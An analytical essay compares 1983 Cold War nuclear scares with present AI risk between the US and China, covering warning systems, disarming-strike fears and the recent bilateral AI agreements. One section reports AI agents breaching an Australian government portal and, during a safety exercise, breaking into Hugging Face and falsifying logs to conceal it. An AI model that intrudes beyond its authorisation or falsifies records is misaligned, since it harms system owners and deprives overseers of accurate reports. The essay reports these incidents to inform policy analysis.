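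These questions are better than the history behind them. The KGB's computer system was unfinished in 1983, and the model that produced the 45 percent score may have belonged to the Defence Ministry. Blank says that the KGB employed more than 200 people just to enter data, but by August 1984 the agency had filled only about 50 posts on RYaN's central staff. He also writes that Soviet leaders had convinced themselves by November 1983 that an American first strike was probable, but most of the officers interviewed later denied this. People, not software, wrote the alarming reports that KGB stations sent to Moscow, and their orders assumed the worst. The fault that worries Blank existed without the software, so a government cannot avoid it just by keeping computers out of its warning staff.

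*How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, argues that a machine trained on the doctrines of the day might have started a war in each of the Cuban missile crisis, the false alarm of September 1983 and Able Archer. In 1962 almost all of Kennedy's advisers wanted air strikes on Cuba. A machine might have taken the five missiles falsely reported in September 1983 for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership, and during Able Archer that November it would probably have recommended at least an American nuclear alert. According to the commentary, a very good AI might still have chosen restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people.

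The record of 1983 supports this argument less than it seems to. Petrov dismissed the alarm, but the General Staff agreed with him at once, so his was not the only good judgment involved. Soviet doctrine also gave the Politburo a part in any decision to pre-empt, and a machine that had learned the doctrine would have learned that rule too. Perroots did not know about the nuclear preparations in Poland, because the NSA reported them four weeks later, so the commentary is wrong to say that he watched the Soviets load real warheads and decided not to respond in kind.

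This delay suggests a danger that Brookings does not discuss. A system that sorted intercepts in minutes might have shown Perroots the alert in Poland on 5 November, but it might also have shown him how few Soviet aircraft were involved. Faster intelligence would have made his decision harder, and nobody can say what he would have decided.

Other comparisons are broader. A column in ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, uses Able Archer to argue that China and the United States should agree to limit AI in nuclear decisions. A Just Security article does not discuss AI, but asks whether Russian and Chinese intelligence services can work out American intentions when American politics is so polarised, and whether they tell their leaders the truth.

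### Warning, speed and secret activity

The KGB's orders listed the signs officers should look for, and the officers reported them. A modern warning system could develop a similar bias from its training data. If its designers train it on war games in which the enemy attacks under cover of an exercise, it will learn that exercises come before attacks. History contains no nuclear surprise attack hidden in an exercise, but it does contain thousands of harmless exercises, which the designers may not have included. Software could also do better than the KGB by recognising when three reports repeat one rumour and by recording the quiet days that KGB stations had little reason to mention.

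In 1983 Soviet leaders feared that NATO's missile placements would cut their decision time, whereas a government that uses AI can cut its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, as saying that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before their adversaries. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Liao worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An American commander who believes Chinese forces are seeking faster decisions has a reason to speed up too, and so the dilemma starts again. But a system that sorts warning data in one minute instead of ten also gives a leader nine more minutes to think, if nobody uses the time saved to act sooner.

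The third similarity is secret activity. In the early 1980s, it could hide the cause of a Soviet alert from American analysts. An analyst trying to explain a Chinese alert today would need to know what American software had recently been doing in Chinese networks. Some of that software might belong to a secret programme that the analyst is not cleared to know about, and some to a company that has told nobody about it.

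### Fear of a disarming strike

Chinese officials and scholars worry, as Warsaw Pact analysts did, that accurate American missiles and missile defences could together disarm their side. They have more reason to worry, since China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union had. In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia called the American missile defence plan, Golden Dome, destabilising and objected to weapons for destroying missiles before launch. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar, argued in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) that China could not count on its nuclear forces surviving an American first strike and relied instead on American doubts about destroying all of them.

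AI could reduce those doubts. China keeps many of its missiles on trucks that move and hide. An attacker has to find each truck in satellite images and hit it before it moves again. Software that searches the images faster makes that easier. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and accuracy were already making it harder to protect weapons by hiding or hardening them.

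An example with invented numbers shows how targeting and missile defence combine. Suppose a state has 20 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each launcher. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent. A defence that stops half of the surviving missiles cuts each launcher's chance of landing a warhead from 10 percent to 5.

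| Chance of destroying each launcher | Attacker destroys all 20 | At least one missile lands, no defence | At least one lands, defence stops half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% | 88% | 64% |
| 98% | 67% | 33% | 18% |

A small improvement, from 90 to 98 percent, turns a strike that would probably fail into one that would probably succeed. In practice the attacker would be less sure, because a decoy that fooled the software once would probably fool it several times. A Chinese planner could still fear such a strike without believing that any American president wants to try it, if he thinks one might be tempted in a crisis.

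The US Defense Department's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a growing arsenal and a move towards launching some missiles on warning, before an attack lands. A state that feared a disarming strike would have good reason to do this, but launching on warning would also make a false alarm like Petrov's more dangerous. On AI, American officials talk more about keeping the American lead. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. So the fear of a disarming strike appears mainly on the weaker side, as it did in 1983, and is again mostly about the coming years. The joint statement of 2025 criticises American plans but is not evidence that Beijing expects an attack soon.

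### What is different about AI

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could count missiles as each side destroyed them. A trained AI model is a set of files that a government can copy, so an inspector who watched it delete one copy would learn very little. The same model might also be used both to summarise hospital records and to sort target photographs.

Advanced chips are easier to count, but Washington treats them as a way to stay ahead. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move. Washington still licenses sales of a less advanced Nvidia chip, the H200.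 Like the end of the grain embargo, this offers weak reassurance, because a hostile government might also allow sales that profit an American company.

The Pershing II belonged to the US Army, so a president could promise to withdraw it. But private companies build the most capable American AI models, and the government may not know what those companies are running. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, either government could honestly deny something one of its companies had done.

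Officials who find an intruder in a computer network can also usually investigate before they decide how to respond, whereas a Pershing launch would have left Soviet leaders only a few minutes. An intrusion into the systems that control nuclear weapons would be an exception, because a government that found one might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and minutes would matter again. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that communication about such an incident should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

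### An agent in a government system

In 2026 Australia said that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. But the researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same article, wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was "unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that no deliberate attack was under way.

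Any account of how a rival would interpret such an intrusion is inference, but an earlier incident offers some clues. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, VOA reports. KGB officers had worried that an exercise might conceal a planned attack, whereas this exercise led to a real attack that nobody had ordered.

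If AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry in the same way, the company running them might not discover it for days. In the meantime, Beijing might ask Washington whether Americans were responsible, and American officials, after checking with the company, might honestly but wrongly deny it. When the truth emerged, Chinese officials would have good reason to think the denial was a lie.

The falsified logs matter too, because concealment used to be a fair sign of intent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an official first thinks an attack and an accident equally likely. If 90 percent of attackers hide their tracks and only 10 percent of runaway programs do, finding hidden tracks should raise his estimate of an attack to 90 percent. If 60 percent of runaway agents also hide their tracks, it should rise only to 60 percent. This makes an innocent explanation easier to believe, but it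 also makes a real attack harder to recognise.

An apology should not change his estimate, because a government that had ordered the attack would apologise too. Handing over the company's logs and letting foreign investigators question its engineers would be more convincing. If 80 percent of governments did this after an accident and 20 percent did it after an attack, the chance of an accident would rise from 40 percent to about 73 percent.

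Some officials would suspect a deliberate attack, because a state could use a commercial agent and then blame the company. The KGB's directive of February 1983 similarly warned that the West might attack under the guise of manoeuvres. The victim's own analysts might still think the intrusion was an accident, and the rival would need to hear that from them. In 1983, Moscow did not hear that American analysts doubted the Soviet Union had knowingly shot down a civilian Korean airliner.

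### What the present remedies cover

Washington and Beijing have agreed on several steps since 2024.

| Step | What the governments have said | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear decisions, late 2024 | AI should not decide to start a nuclear war | How either side could check |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | They will set up a channel for "SI incidents" (Washington) or "AI incidents" (Beijing) | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
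| Dialogue, September 2026 | They will exchange views on risks and benefits | Whether the armed forces will take part |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | People must take part in major operations (Bessent); AI must stay under human control (Xi) | What "major" means, and whether anyone will write it down |

Xi and President Joe Biden reached the first agreement. Brookings says that five years of unofficial talks it convened with Tsinghua University in Beijing laid the groundwork. Neither leader is likely to want to hand such a decision to a machine, so the pledge reveals little about either side's intentions. It would not have helped much in 1983 either, when people made every decision and the danger came from what they believed and what their intelligence services told them. A rule that somebody must check the original reports behind a machine's warning would come closer to addressing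 RYaN's problem. The Brookings commentary proposes extending the ban to conventional strikes on nuclear-capable weapons, which is sensible because a commander might order one without thinking of it as the start of a nuclear war.

The September agreements came out of a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the White House and the Chinese State Council that are almost identical, except that one uses "SI" and the other "AI". The leaders' own remarks differed more. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as saying before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Xi spoke at the White House of keeping AI under human control. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that two days after the announcement,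 Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue but also wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance.

The incident channel is the most useful of these steps because it deals with the problem that the Australian and Hugging Face cases raise. VOA quotes Triolo as saying that an agent's unauthorised entry into either country's websites would be a likely reason to use it. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If they did, they might never discuss an agent that only read files in a government database, although the victim could easily take it for a spy. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in The Straits Times who would staff the channel on each side.

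That last question matters because economic officials run the dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first round in September. Officials were preparing the next, due on 27 November, within the framework for trade talks. Bessent said the purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But as treasury secretary, he may know no more about secret operations in Chinese networks than most American diplomats knew about the bomber flights of 1981. Unless military and intelligence officers take part, he could sincerely pass on a false assurance.

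Bessent also announced the November understanding. After Shenzhen he said both leaders had agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Global Times account reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In 1983 Reagan and Andropov quarrelled over a Soviet moratorium that promised less in its detailed terms than it seemed to. An oral understanding that each side describes differently could lead to a similar quarrel, and an accusation of bad faith might do more harm than having no understanding.

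The September texts include nothing about advance notice of tests. Bessent expects the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, which is useful but would not warn the other side that a particular test was about to start. If China told Washington that it would run attacking agents against a dummy network for a week, and one escaped into an American system, American officials would have a reason to think of an accident first. A government planning an attack could give the same notice, as NATO could have done with Able Archer, so notice would work best if the other side could also see records of the test afterwards.

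Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner proposed stronger signals in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), arguing that governments and companies can make their intentions credible through pledges that would be damaging to break. One of their examples is the American company Anthropic, which held back an early version of its AI model Claude to avoid speeding up competition. A foreign government could not easily tell whether a company had waited for safety or business reasons, and one company's restraint is weak evidence of what the Pentagon is doing.

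The nearest equivalent to Akhromeev's acceptance of inspections in 1986 would be to let the rival's experts test a military warning or targeting system. A state with hostile plans would avoid this because the tests would reveal so much. A peaceful state might also refuse, because the rival could use what it learned to copy or fool the system. Governments could start smaller, for example by letting foreign experts examine how a warning system passes its conclusions to a human officer without showing them the model. But Chan told The Straits Times that any arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

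### The case against the analogy

If Miles is right, the Soviet Union had no working alarm system in 1983 and its leaders never thought that Able Archer was an attack, so the two sides were not close to a war that software could have triggered. This is a strong objection to Blank, who writes that RYaN and Able Archer took the Cold War to the brink of Armageddon. It is much weaker against the narrower comparisons, because the KGB's reporting rule existed whether or not anyone in the Politburo was frightened, and the American estimate of May 1984 misread Soviet fear even though no war was near.

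The sceptic could add that the leaders know each other. Reagan had met no Soviet leader as president by November 1983. Shenzhen was Trump and Xi's third meeting of 2026, after Beijing and Washington, and they expected a fourth in Miami in December. This is an advantage, because a president who has just met his rival can ask him directly about a strange intrusion. But regular meetings do not remove the rivalry. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new chip restrictions as a test of the limits of the two leaders' goodwill.

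The models may also be more cautious than the comparisons assume. Those that Jensen and colleagues tested very rarely recommended using a nuclear weapon. But a warning system could cause trouble without recommending a strike if it alerted a nervous officer that an exercise looked like an attack.

The hardest objection to answer comes from Liao, who is worried about military AI. He told VOA there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. Historians of 1983 can argue about particular orders, such as the one to the air units in Poland, and about what Minter would have done if he had known of it, while writers on military AI mostly have to invent the orders, the officers who receive them and the officers' reasons for believing them.
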